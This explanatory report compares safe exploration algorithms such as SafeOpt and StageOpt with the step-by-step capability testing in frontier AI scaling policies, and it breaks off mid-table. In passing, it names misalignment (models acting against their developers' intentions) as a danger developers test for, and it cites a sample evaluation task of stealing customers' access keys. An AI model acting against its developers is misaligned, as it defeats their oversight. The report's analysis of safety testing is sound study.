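# Safe exploration algorithms as a model for scaling AI step by step

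## What safe exploration is and why AI scaling invites the comparison

Safe exploration is the problem of learning how an unknown system behaves by experimenting on it while never (or almost never) causing serious harm. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and control engineering have worked on it since at least the 2000s, and some of their algorithms come with mathematical guarantees. Many of these algorithms start from settings known to be safe, try something slightly different, measure the result, and use it to decide how far to go next.

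Companies that build the most capable AI models describe a similar process. They build a somewhat stronger model, test it for dangerous abilities, and continue if the test results and safeguards allow it. This similarity raises the question of whether the guarantees of safe exploration apply to building AI in steps. The answer depends a good deal on the details of both.

### Trials that do lasting harm

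The textbook setting for learning by trial is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) traces it back to Herbert Robbins in 1952. A gambler facing a row of machines does not know how often each one pays out and wants to win as much as possible in total. Playing the machine with the best record so far is exploitation. Playing another to learn more about it is exploration, which usually means winning less in the short run.

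Suppose machine A has paid out on 60 of 100 plays and machine B on 2 of 5. A looks better, but five plays are too few to estimate B's rate well. A margin of two standard errors gives a range of roughly 0.50 to 0.70 for A's true rate and zero to about 0.84 for B's. Many bandit algorithms choose the machine whose range has the highest top end, which here is B. They do this because B could still turn out to be excellent.

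With slot machines, the worst outcome is a lost coin. Now suppose that a "payout" means a patient comes through a treatment unhurt. The bottom of the range then matters more than the top, and B's bottom is zero. Much of safe exploration consists of this switch to pessimism about how safe an untried option is, while staying optimistic about how useful it might be.

Sui and colleagues worked on a real case of this kind, in which a tetraplegic patient received electrical stimulation of the spinal cord through a 32-channel electrode, meant to help the patient grip. There are a great many possible stimulation patterns, and nobody knows beforehand which ones are bad. Bad patterns are often painful and can set back rehabilitation. The researchers therefore began with well-studied therapies and moved to similar ones, reasoning that similar therapies should not differ too much in effect or safety.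 Their algorithm, StageOpt, first expanded the range of patterns it could show to be safe, then searched that range for the most useful one.

Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm never selected an unsafe pattern, and after about 400 rounds its patterns were clearly better than the physicians' best choice. The conclusion that it had found the whole safe region was the physicians' own judgement. The trial is good evidence that the method can work on a person, but because it had only one patient, it gives little evidence about how often the method would work.

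The task is to find the setting *x* with the highest usefulness *f(x)* while trying only settings that satisfy *g(x) ≥ h*. Here *g* is the unknown safety function, which measures how safe each setting is, and *h* is the safety threshold. The settings known to be safe before exploration starts are called the safe seed. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting tried while the safe region is growing meets the threshold, where δ is a failure probability that the user picks in advance. This guarantee applies only if the seed really is safe, the safety function does not change too quickly from one setting to the next, and the measurement noise is well behaved.

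### The problem in AI safety

Safe exploration became a standard topic in AI safety with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which lists it among five practical research problems about accidents. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping, but not with putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The paper also discusses a robot helicopter, which can crash into the ground.

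Common exploration methods don't account for this. Epsilon-greedy, a popular one, picks a random action a small fraction of the time. If a helicopter's controller issued 50 commands a second and chose 1 percent of them at random, the helicopter would receive a random command every two seconds on average. Another method, R-max, assumes that anything untried is good until experience shows otherwise, which is a dangerous assumption near the ground. Amodei and colleagues add that cleverer exploration could be more dangerous, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more damage than one that acts at random.

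Engineers often handle the problem by hard-coding safeguards, such as a routine that makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but the designers of an agent that runs a power grid probably could not list every danger. Amodei and colleagues therefore point to more general approaches. One is to let the agent explore freely inside a region where it can recover from even its worst action, as a quadcopter can high above the ground. Another is to permit a risky move, such as a dive, only if a trusted controller could still recover from it in time.

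The algorithms that researchers have since developed fall mostly into three families:

- Safe Bayesian optimization, to which StageOpt belongs, builds a statistical model of the unknown safety function and admits a new setting only if the most pessimistic reading of the data, combined with a limit on how fast safety can change, still clears the threshold.
- Conservative bandits tolerate some bad trials, but keep the running total of reward from falling more than a set fraction below what a known default option would have earned.
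- Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent that acts over many linked steps to earn as much reward as possible while its expected total harm stays under a fixed limit.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses a limit on how fast safety can change to expand a known-safe set for agents in unpredictable environments. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) brings the idea to language models. It starts from a model whose behaviour is already acceptable and limits how far a newly optimized version may depart from it. The method measures departure by how many times more likely the new version is to give a particular answer than the old one. It then uses data from the old version to find the largest ratio that keeps expected harm under a limit set by the user. One test case is medical question answering, where the harm is a false claim. The guarantee covers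 average harm, so individual answers can still be bad.

All of this relies on the new thing being close to something already tried. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, makes this precise for cases where a single mistake can be irreparable. At each turn the learner either abstains, which always earns zero, or acts, which earns at most 1 and can lose without limit. Plaut proves that if every situation is far from the learner's past experience, the learner has no safe way to find out where acting would earn a positive reward, and it cannot bring its average shortfall against the best possible behaviour down to zero. Plaut's algorithm acts only in situations close enough to past experience that an error would not be catastrophic.

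### Frontier scaling and how developers test it

*Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval rules for frontier AI, defines frontier AI as any generally capable model that performs near the state of the art. Frontier scaling means building successively more capable frontier models. The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines scaling as broadly increasing the capabilities of AI systems, "either through increasing compute used in training or through algorithmic improvements". Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. As of 2024, it had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, according to *Certified Safe*.

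Better algorithms also make models stronger, so raw compute understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this by counting gains in software efficiency as if they were extra hardware. If a developer doubles its training compute and also finds a method that gets the same result with half the computation, its effective compute quadruples.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites researcher Tom Davidson's model of the transition from AI that can do 20 percent of human cognitive work to AI that can do nearly all of it. The transition corresponds to a ten-thousandfold increase in effective compute, and Davidson's median estimate is that it would take three years. A developer that stopped to test at every fourfold increase would stop about seven times along the way, compared with 564 trials for the spinal cord patient.

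At each stop, the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developers most often test whether a model can help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or automating AI research. Most of the developers METR surveyed also commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look harmless.

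A frontier safety policy ties these tests to decisions through a developer's published rules, which link capability thresholds to the safeguards each one requires. The idea goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), in which METR proposed that a developer should state what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go further until those protections improve. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, lists the usual components: capability thresholds, a commitment to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, a protocol of safety measures for handling them, and a commitment to pause if the developer cannot put those measures in place.

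Practice is more uneven than that list suggests. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies, of which nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. The policies also change quickly. Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.1 by April.

### Where the two resemble each other

A developer scaling AI step by step proceeds much like a safe exploration algorithm. It starts from models that it believes to be safe, builds one that goes a little further, tests it, and then moves again, adds safeguards or stops. The existing models correspond to the safe seed, the increase in effective compute to the distance moved, and the evaluations to the measurements. The explorer is a company rather than a robot, as it was for Amodei and colleagues in 2016, and it explores the range of models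 that it could build.

The method also appeals for a similar reason in both cases. Physicians had no theory to predict which stimulation patterns would hurt, so they relied on similarity to known patterns. AI developers likewise cannot work out from first principles everything that a model with four times the effective compute will be able to do, so they rely on the previous model and its test results, and hope the next model will not be too different.

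The comparison has some obvious weaknesses, though. One concerns the reason for believing that current models are safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an "inability argument" that developers might give, which holds that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried. This kind of argument gets weaker with every increase in capability, which is the purpose of scaling. The spinal cord patient was in a better position, because a new stimulation pattern could just as well turn out safer than the old one.

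The comparison is also strained because each new model is in some respects unprecedented. Anthropic conceded in its 2023 policy that its higher safety levels describe systems nobody has built, so the scheme had an unavoidable element of "building the airplane while flying it". Scaling is ordinary exploration if the next model is close to the last one in the sense that matters for safety, but otherwise it looks more like the situation in which Plaut proves that no safe way to explore exists. Effective compute measures how much went into a model, and it is far from obvious that models with similar effective compute have similar capabilities.

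No published paper appears to formalize frontier AI scaling as a safe exploration problem, so this report largely assembles the comparison from sources that treat one or the other. The nearest formal work is an economics paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), which models a firm scaling up a technology that may be good or bad. The firm learns which it is as it scales and as time passes, and it can pause scaling but never reverse it. The paper shows that a cap on the rate of scaling, adjusted as information arrives, gives the best worst-case result across the ways the firm might learn and the preferences it might have. But the objective is to maximize expected benefit, with no rule against crossing a safety threshold, so the model allows a risky step if its expected benefit is high enough, whereas a safe Bayesian optimization algorithm would reject that step.

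Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of operating a model month after month from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. In Gan's model, only accumulated safety research makes the advance less dangerous, so slowing down makes it safer only by leaving time for that research. In safe exploration, the protection comes from the test after each move, which determines how far the next one may go. A developer following Gan's model could therefore pause, do the safety research and then proceed at full speed, whereas in safe exploration the size of the step matters however long the pause before it.

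In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) show that releasing a language model, letting users select data from its use, and training the next model on that data amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody explicitly specified. Their formal account of repeated deployment as a learning process does not include a safety constraint.

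Safe exploration algorithms come with a theorem that scaling policies lack: if certain conditions hold, then with a stated probability no step will cross the threshold. The question is which parts of that guarantee carry over to frontier AI, and what would have to be true of AI models and developers' tests of them for those parts to hold.

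## How an algorithm expands a known-safe region

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, proved a theorem of this kind for an algorithm called SafeOpt. StageOpt, the algorithm in the spinal cord trial, expands its safe region by the same rule. For both, the user lists the settings that the algorithm may try, names a safe seed and a safety threshold *h*, and supplies a Lipschitz constant *L*, which is the most that safety can change per unit of distance between two settings. The user also supplies a Gaussian process prior, a statistical description of the unknown function before any measurements, which the algorithms use to turn a few noisy readings into bounds on the function at every setting. The expansion rule is easier to follow without the Gaussian process.

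### The rule on a single dial

Suppose a machine has one dial, *x*, which starts at 0. Its true safety is *g(x) = 6 − 0.5x* and the threshold is zero, so the machine becomes unsafe past *x* = 12. The operator does not know this formula, but she knows that *x* = 0 is safe, assumes *L* = 1, and has an instrument accurate to within 0.5.

She measures at 0 and reads 6. The true value might be as low as 5.5, which is her lower confidence bound. Since safety can drop by at most 1 for each unit that the dial moves, every setting up to 5.5 must still be at or above zero, and all of those settings join the safe set. In general, a setting *x′* joins the safe set if some setting *x* that is already in it satisfies

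ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where *ℓ(x)* is the lower confidence bound at *x* and *d(x, x′)* is the distance between the two settings. A move to a setting that passes this test is a certified step.

The operator now turns the dial to 5.5 and measures again. The table shows five measurements, assuming that each reading is exactly right. She can't tell that the readings are exact, so she subtracts 0.5 every time.

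| Setting tried | True safety | Lower bound | Farthest setting certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 5.5 | 3.25 | 2.75 | 8.25 |
| 8.25 | 1.875 | 1.375 | 9.625 |
| 9.625 | 1.1875 | 0.6875 | 10.3125 |
| 10.3125 | 0.84375 | 0.34375 | 10.65625 |

Each step is half as long as the one before, and the steps add up to 11, so the dial approaches 11 without reaching it. True safety at 11 is 0.5, and the instrument's possible error could account for all of that. The stretch between 11 and 12 is safe, but she can't show this.

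The longest step the rule allows is the lower bound's distance above the threshold, divided by *L*, so the allowed step shrinks as the safety margin shrinks. A developer that quadrupled its effective compute at every stage, whatever its tests showed, would break this rule once the margin became too small for a step of that size.

The measurement after each step matters as much as the length of the step. Before measuring at 5.5, the operator could show only that safety there was at least zero. She then measured 3.25, because safety had fallen only half as fast as she had allowed for. If it had fallen at the full rate of 1 per unit, the edge would have been at 6, and the reading at 5.5 would have left her no margin for another step.

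Some variations on the example show what each input does:

- A larger *L* costs time. With *L* = 2 the dial still approaches 11, but takes 17 steps instead of 7 to come within 0.1 of it. An *L* below the true slope of 0.5 is dangerous (at 0.25, the first step could go to 22), and it is doubtful whether anyone can know the right value in a real problem.
- Bad luck with the instrument costs reach. If every reading were 0.5 too low, the dial would stall at 10. If every reading were 0.5 too high, it would approach 12. No combination of errors within the stated range takes it past 12.
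- Small steps have to be available. If the dial could only stop at multiples of 4, the operator would get to 4, where her lower bound is 3.5 and the next stop is 4 away. She could never certify 8, although 8 is safe with a margin of 2.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) proposes LoSBO, an algorithm that works much as the operator does, with a fixed error bound and a Lipschitz constant. SafeOpt and StageOpt instead use error bounds that tighten as data come in.

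### Bounds from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the unknown function's values at any finite set of settings are jointly normally distributed. A kernel, written *k(x, x′)*, specifies how strongly the values at *x* and *x′* vary together. Commonly used kernels shrink as settings get farther apart, so a reading at one setting gives a lot of information about nearby settings and very little about distant ones.

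After *t* readings *yₜ*, the prediction at a setting *x* has a mean and a variance:

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here *kₜ(x)* lists the kernel values between *x* and each measured setting, *Kₜ* is the table of kernel values among the measured settings, *I* is the identity matrix and *σ²* is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance starts at *k(x, x)* and falls as readings accumulate near *x*.

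With a single reading, the formulas reduce to simple arithmetic. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the reading is 2. At the measured setting, the prediction is 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The prediction is below 2 because the formulas account for noise by pulling it towards the prior mean. At a neighbour whose kernel value with the measured setting is 0.8, the prediction is 1.28 with a standard deviation of 0.70. At a distant setting with a kernel value of 0.1, the prediction is 0.16 with a standard deviation of 1.00, almost the same as before the reading.

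The algorithm turns these predictions into confidence intervals by going a certain number of standard deviations either way:

μₜ₋₁(x) ± βₜ σₜ₋₁(x)

The multiplier *βₜ* is the confidence factor. If it were 2, the lower bounds in the example would be 0.71 at the measured setting, −0.12 at the neighbour and −1.83 at the distant setting. Only the measured setting's own lower bound would be above a threshold of zero.

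Two standard deviations may sound like plenty, but the interval has to contain the true value at every setting in every round, and the algorithm decides where to measure next by looking at earlier results. In the StageOpt paper, Sui and colleagues use

βₜ = B + σ √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

where *δ* is the failure probability and *B* is an upper bound on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is the family of functions that the kernel can build. The norm is roughly a measure of how complicated the function is by the kernel's standards. The quantity *γₜ* is the information capacity, the most that *t* well-placed measurements could reveal about the function. Later measurements overlap with earlier ones, so for many common kernels it grows more slowly than the number of measurements.

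If *B* = 1, *σ* = 0.5, the information capacity is 5 and *δ* = 0.05, then *βₜ* is about 3.1. Cutting *δ* fifty-fold, to 0.001, raises *βₜ* only to about 3.5, because *δ* enters through a logarithm. Greater confidence therefore requires only slightly wider intervals, provided that the assumptions hold. The SafeOpt paper used an older formula with much larger constants. With the same inputs, its intervals in round 10 would extend about 470 standard deviations on either side. Bounds that wide can stop exploration altogether, and implementations have usually set the factor to a constant such as 2 instead. Fiedler and colleagues point out that this forfeits the guarantee.

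The formula does not require the unknown function to be a random draw from the Gaussian process. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig note in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) that an adversary could choose the function, as long as its norm stays within the bound. The Gaussian process is a way to compute intervals, and the probability in the guarantee comes from the measurement noise.

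### Choosing what to measure

SafeOpt intersects each new confidence interval for a setting with the earlier ones, so the lower bound can never fall and the safe set can never shrink. The algorithm has no rule for removing a setting once it has been certified safe.

The algorithm looks for expanders because measuring at random inside the safe set would waste trials. An expander is a safe setting *x* whose upper confidence bound *uₜ(x)* is high enough that a good result could add at least one new setting to the safe set, meaning that *uₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h* for some *x′* outside the set. This test can use the upper bound, rather than the lower bound used for certification, because *x* is already safe and a disappointing result wastes only one trial.

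The algorithm selects the candidate with the widest interval. On the dial, after the first reading, safety at *x* could lie anywhere from 5.5 − *x* to 6.5 + *x*. Among safe settings, that range is widest at 5.5, so the operator went straight to the boundary. With a Gaussian process, repeated measurements can narrow an interval, so SafeOpt may spend many rounds inside the same safe set before it has enough evidence to enlarge it.

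SafeOpt also has to find the most useful setting. In its original form, one function measures both usefulness and safety, as when a doctor wants the strongest muscle response and also requires a minimum response. Alongside the expanders, SafeOpt tracks potential maximizers, the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound found so far. Each round, it measures the most uncertain setting in either group.

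A simpler method, Safe-UCB, always tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound. The SafeOpt paper tests it on 100 random functions with 100 different safe seeds each. Safe-UCB did worse on average because it neglected unpromising settings just above the threshold, and sometimes a better region could be reached only by trying those settings. Expanding a safe region means trying settings that nobody would otherwise want to use.

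In its first stage, StageOpt measures only expanders, until their intervals are narrower than a chosen tolerance *ε* or a set number of rounds has passed. In its second, it follows an ordinary optimistic rule inside the safe set, choosing the setting with the highest *μ + βσ* for usefulness. Separating the stages helps when usefulness and safety are unrelated quantities, such as gripping force and temperature, because the algorithm never has to compare uncertainty about one with uncertainty about the other. StageOpt can also handle several safety functions at once, admitting a setting only if it passes the test for all of them. In simulations by Sui and colleagues, its safe region grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and it reached a good setting sooner.

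### What the guarantee says

Besides a safe seed, a valid Lipschitz constant and noise that rarely takes extreme values, the theorem for StageOpt's expansion stage requires that each safety function obeys the norm bound *B* and that *βₜ* follows the formula. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, both of these hold:

- Every setting that the algorithm tries satisfies *g(x) ≥ h*.
- After at most *t\** measurements, the safe set includes every setting that is reachable from the seed at accuracy *ε*.

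The set of reachable settings starts as the seed. Assuming measurement can determine the safety function to within *ε*, the set grows to include every *x′* for which some *x* already in it has *g(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h*. This step repeats until it adds no new settings. On the dial, *ε* = 0.5 gives the settings from 0 to 11, where the operator stopped making progress, and *ε* = 0 gives the settings up to 12. The algorithm's final safe set contains all of the smaller set and nothing outside the larger one.

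SafeOpt's version of the theorem gives the same safety guarantee. It also guarantees that, after enough measurements, the setting the algorithm recommends is within *ε* of the best one in the reachable region.

The proof that every trial is safe takes one line for each new setting. Suppose that everything in the safe set so far is safe, and that *x* certifies *x′*. Then

h ≤ ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ g(x′)

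The first inequality is the admission rule. The second holds if the confidence interval at *x* contains the true value, and the third is the Lipschitz assumption. Since *x′* is now safe too, it can be used to certify other points, so each certification depends on earlier ones, back to the seed. A mistake in any step can therefore spread to everything certified afterwards. The third inequality fails if there is a jump, meaning a change larger than *L* allows for the distance moved.

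The failure probability *δ* covers the entire run, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the risk of each trial and harder to meet with other methods. Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with constrained expected improvement, which controls risk only trial by trial. To hold the total risk over 100 trials to 10 percent, they had to limit the risk of each trial to 0.1 percent, which made constrained expected improvement so conservative that it failed to find the best setting.

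The safety guarantee holds from the first measurement, and *t\** affects only how long full expansion might take. The bound on *t\** grows with the number of reachable settings and with 1/*ε*², so halving *ε* at least quadruples the bound. The theorems also don't limit how much usefulness the algorithm gives up along the way. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) treat this as a gap in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* and give a variant that limits the total shortfall. The variant also drops the Lipschitz constant and admits a setting only if that setting's own lower bound clears the threshold.

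### Safe regions that the algorithm never finds

Suppose the dial were unsafe between 12 and 15 and safe again beyond 15, with the most useful setting at 20. The operator could reach 20 only by trying an unsafe setting or by starting with a seed beyond 15. A certificate covers every setting within a certain distance of a measured one, so a certificate that extended from below 12 to past 15 would also cover the unsafe settings in between, which cannot happen if the assumptions hold.

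The algorithm may also be unable to follow a path on which every setting is safe. If safety dips to 0.3 at some point and measurements are accurate only to 0.5, the algorithm has no margin there to certify the next setting, so it stops.

This limit applies to any algorithm with the same information. In the SafeOpt paper, Sui and colleagues observe that no method that learns the function only to within *ε* could establish that a setting outside the reachable region is safe, so they compare SafeOpt with the best reachable setting rather than the best setting overall. "Fully explored" therefore means explored from a particular starting point. Two users with different seeds could end up with quite different answers, even though the theorem's guarantee holds for both.

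### Trials on animals, a patient and drones

The SafeOpt paper reports tests on two sets of real data. One recorded muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries after 351 electrical stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. The algorithm had to find configurations that produced strong activity without choosing any whose response fell below a threshold. GP-UCB, an optimizer with no safety rule, chose configurations below the threshold rather quickly, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable region.

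The other test used film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, GP-UCB's fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all rated above the threshold. Across all users, SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations, meaning films rated below the threshold, but very rarely.

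The human trial with StageOpt came three years later. The algorithm learned which patterns helped the patient grip from comparisons between each pattern and the one before, but it used numerical scores for safety because the guarantee requires them. It optimized only the electrode pattern, while the researchers searched exhaustively over a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. The method also assumes that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same over the ten weeks, which is awkward for a treatment meant to produce recovery. Sui and colleagues leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

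Drones show more clearly how the algorithm behaves at the edge of the safe region, because engineers can risk crashing one. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used a modified SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. The algorithm adjusted two numbers that set how strongly the drone reacted to errors in its position and to its velocity. In each trial the drone had to move one metre within five seconds, and a trial counted as safe if the drone did not perform much worse than it had with the initial controller, which was stable but sluggish. The algorithm had 10,000 combinations to choose from, some of which were certain to cause a crash.

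In 30 trials the algorithm found a controller with a smooth, fast response and tried no combination that performed below the threshold. The first few trials stayed very close to the starting point, and later ones spread out as the safe region grew. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, a standard Bayesian optimizer would have begun with a combination that makes the drone unstable, because its uncertainty was greatest there. This version of SafeOpt used a confidence factor of 2 and no Lipschitz constant, so the theorem did not cover it, but the trials are evidence that the approach works in practice.

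The experiment also shows why the seed needs some margin above the safety threshold. The researchers could not set the threshold equal to the initial controller's performance, because the algorithm could not then have classified any nearby controller as safe. In the dial example, this corresponds to a first lower bound of zero, which leaves no room for a step.

In their 2016 experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a more sophisticated controller and at first defined safety similarly, by how closely the drone followed its target position. The algorithm moved towards more and more aggressive controllers, which scored well by that measure but also amplified noise in the sensor readings. The researchers ended the experiment after the first serious crash. Following the target closely no longer meant that the drone was flying safely, and more careful steps would not have helped.

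A second safety function then limited the drone's rotation speed to 0.5 radians per second. The algorithm stopped before violating either constraint. Within those limits, it also found settings with more damping, which let the drone react somewhat faster without spinning too quickly.

In a last set of flights, the drone followed a circle with a radius of one metre while the researchers raised its speed. The safety functions were the rotation limit and a maximum average tracking error of 0.2 metres. The researchers started with data collected at 1 metre per second. Each time, they chose the highest speed at which the algorithm could already show, from what it had learned at lower speeds, that some controller was safe. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second this way. At higher speeds the best controllers were gentler, because the aggressive settings that had worked at 1 metre per second were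 no longer safe. Going any faster would have broken the limit on tracking error.

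## Frontier scaling written in the same form

When Berkenkamp and colleagues raised the drone's speed, they had a numerical setting to adjust, two limits the drone had to stay within, and a measurement after every flight. Frontier scaling has a rough counterpart for each of these. Writing them down makes it possible to check whether a safe exploration algorithm would allow the steps that developers take.

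### What each part stands for

| Part | In the dial example | In frontier scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Setting *x* | Position of the dial | Doublings of effective compute since the starting model |
| Safety function *g(x)* | 6 − 0.5x | How far the model's dangerous capabilities fall short of what the developer's safeguards can handle |
| Threshold *h* | 0 | The point at which the model outgrows those safeguards |
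| Safe seed | *x* = 0 | Models that the developer has tested and judged safe |
| Measurement | A reading accurate to within 0.5 | A dangerous-capability evaluation |
| Certified step | A move no longer than the lower bound divided by *L* | A scale-up no larger than the last model's margin can justify |

If *x* counts doublings of effective compute, a fourfold increase is a distance of two units and a tenfold increase is about 3.3. The edge of the running example, at *x* = 12, is a model with 4,096 times the effective compute of the first one. The safety values are still invented, since nobody has a natural unit for them. Compute is a reasonable choice for *x* because developers have used it themselves. In late 2023, Anthropic described its tests as coming "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve".

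A developer can't read its position on this dial as exactly as the operator could. Anthropic (2023) planned to estimate effective compute from a model's performance, such as how well it predicts unseen text. Part of the distance moved is therefore known only once some or all of the model exists. If a developer plans a fourfold step and later finds that it took a sixfold one, it has moved 2.6 doublings with a certificate for only two.

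The safety function is harder to define, but one test in the 2023 policy shows how it could be measured. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to build a working imitation of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the alarm. The safety function is then 0.5 minus the share of tasks passed, so a model that passes two of the five has a margin of 0.1, and one that passes three has a margin of −0.1. With only five tasks, the margin changes in steps of 0.2, so the measurement is coarse.

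Most developers watch for several dangers. METR lists three for OpenAI and five for Google DeepMind, including harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. StageOpt would admit a new model only if it met the safety threshold for every danger, so the danger with the smallest safety margin would determine the size of the next step.

The threshold in the table depends on safeguards because developers treat it that way. OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. It believed that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security flaws largely by itself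 and work out attacks on many well-defended systems. OpenAI's position was that the model needed stronger safeguards, which amounts to saying that the safe region had to grow before it could include the model. If the threshold were a fixed level of capability, Astra would instead be an unsafe setting that OpenAI had tried.

The seed here is Claude 2. In 2023 Anthropic judged that this model did not yet appear to pose significant risks of catastrophe, but said that the next generation might and that nobody knew how much scaling this would take. The operator of the dial knew more about her starting point. She knew that it was safe and, after one reading, that it was safe by a margin of at least 5.5.

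### How often developers test

Anthropic's 2023 policy came closest to setting a fixed step size. The company committed to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better tools. Because a model could become a concern between tests, the company aimed to design them to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which that would happen.

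Measured in doublings of compute, the buffer is 2.6 and the step is 2. A model that just avoids triggering the alarm is 2.6 doublings short of danger, so the next model, two doublings larger, is still 0.6 doublings short. A certified step works the same way, except that its margin is measured in units of safety instead of compute. Anthropic suggested that it might test models at higher risk levels at every doubling.

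The buffer works only if the developer knows how much compute separates a test score from real danger. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its fixed buffer, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the size it needed. It kept the fourfold compute interval between tests but extended the time interval from three months to six, because the shorter period had led teams to test more often but less thoroughly. It still required a margin, but now judged its size using an affirmative case that its models were "sufficiently far" from the capability thresholds and informal estimates of what further scaling would do.

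The table sets these rules beside the later ones and those of four other developers, as METR quoted them in December 2025.

| Developer | When it tests or reassesses |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, with a sixfold buffer |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Every fourfold increase or six months of improvements after training, with no fixed buffer |
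| Anthropic, July 2026 | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a separate analysis on releasing a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Every frontier model meant for external release, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and updates with unexpectedly large gains |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
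| Naver | Every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold |
| Microsoft | During and after the main training run, before deployment, and at least every six months |

Only Naver's rule and Anthropic's two earlier ones set a multiple. The others depend on releases, the calendar, or a judgement that a model has become notably stronger. OpenAI's rules may change again soon, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework.

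When reports are due at fixed intervals, the amount of scaling between them depends on the speed of progress. In a footnote to its July 2026 policy, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. If progress then doubled in speed, the yearly gain would be 81-fold. Effective compute would double 1.6 times in six months at the baseline speed and 3.2 times at the faster one, so the same reporting schedule would allow a step twice as long.

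Software alone could cause much of this. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, considers a developer whose training compute requirements halve every year. If AI tools made software progress three times as fast, the developer's effective compute would grow eightfold in a year without more chips. The note recommends measuring software progress every two months and committing to a speed limit, under which the developer would not advance faster than its safety procedures can handle.

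According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

METR quotes a policy from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public tests than another company's model that is definitely below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. Unlike SafeOpt's inferences, this one relies on order instead of closeness. On the dial, it would certify every setting to the left of a safe one, however far away, and none to the right. It can spare a company that is catching up a good deal of testing, but it can't help the leading developer.

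### A fixed fourfold step in the running example

Suppose that a developer's position really were the *x* of the running example. Its tests are accurate to within 0.5, it assumes that safety falls by at most 1 per doubling, and it scales fourfold each time. A fourfold step covers two doublings, so the admission rule requires

ℓ(x) − 2L ≥ h

With *L* = 1 and a threshold of zero, a fourfold step has a certificate only if the lower confidence bound at its starting point is at least 2. If the readings happen to be exact, that bound is 5.5 − 0.5*x*, which falls to 2 at *x* = 7, so a fourfold step from any later point has no certificate.

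| Doublings so far | Effective compute | Lower bound | Largest certified scale-up | Fourfold step certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 5.5 | 45× | Yes |
| 2 | 4× | 4.5 | 23× | Yes |
| 4 | 16× | 3.5 | 11× | Yes |
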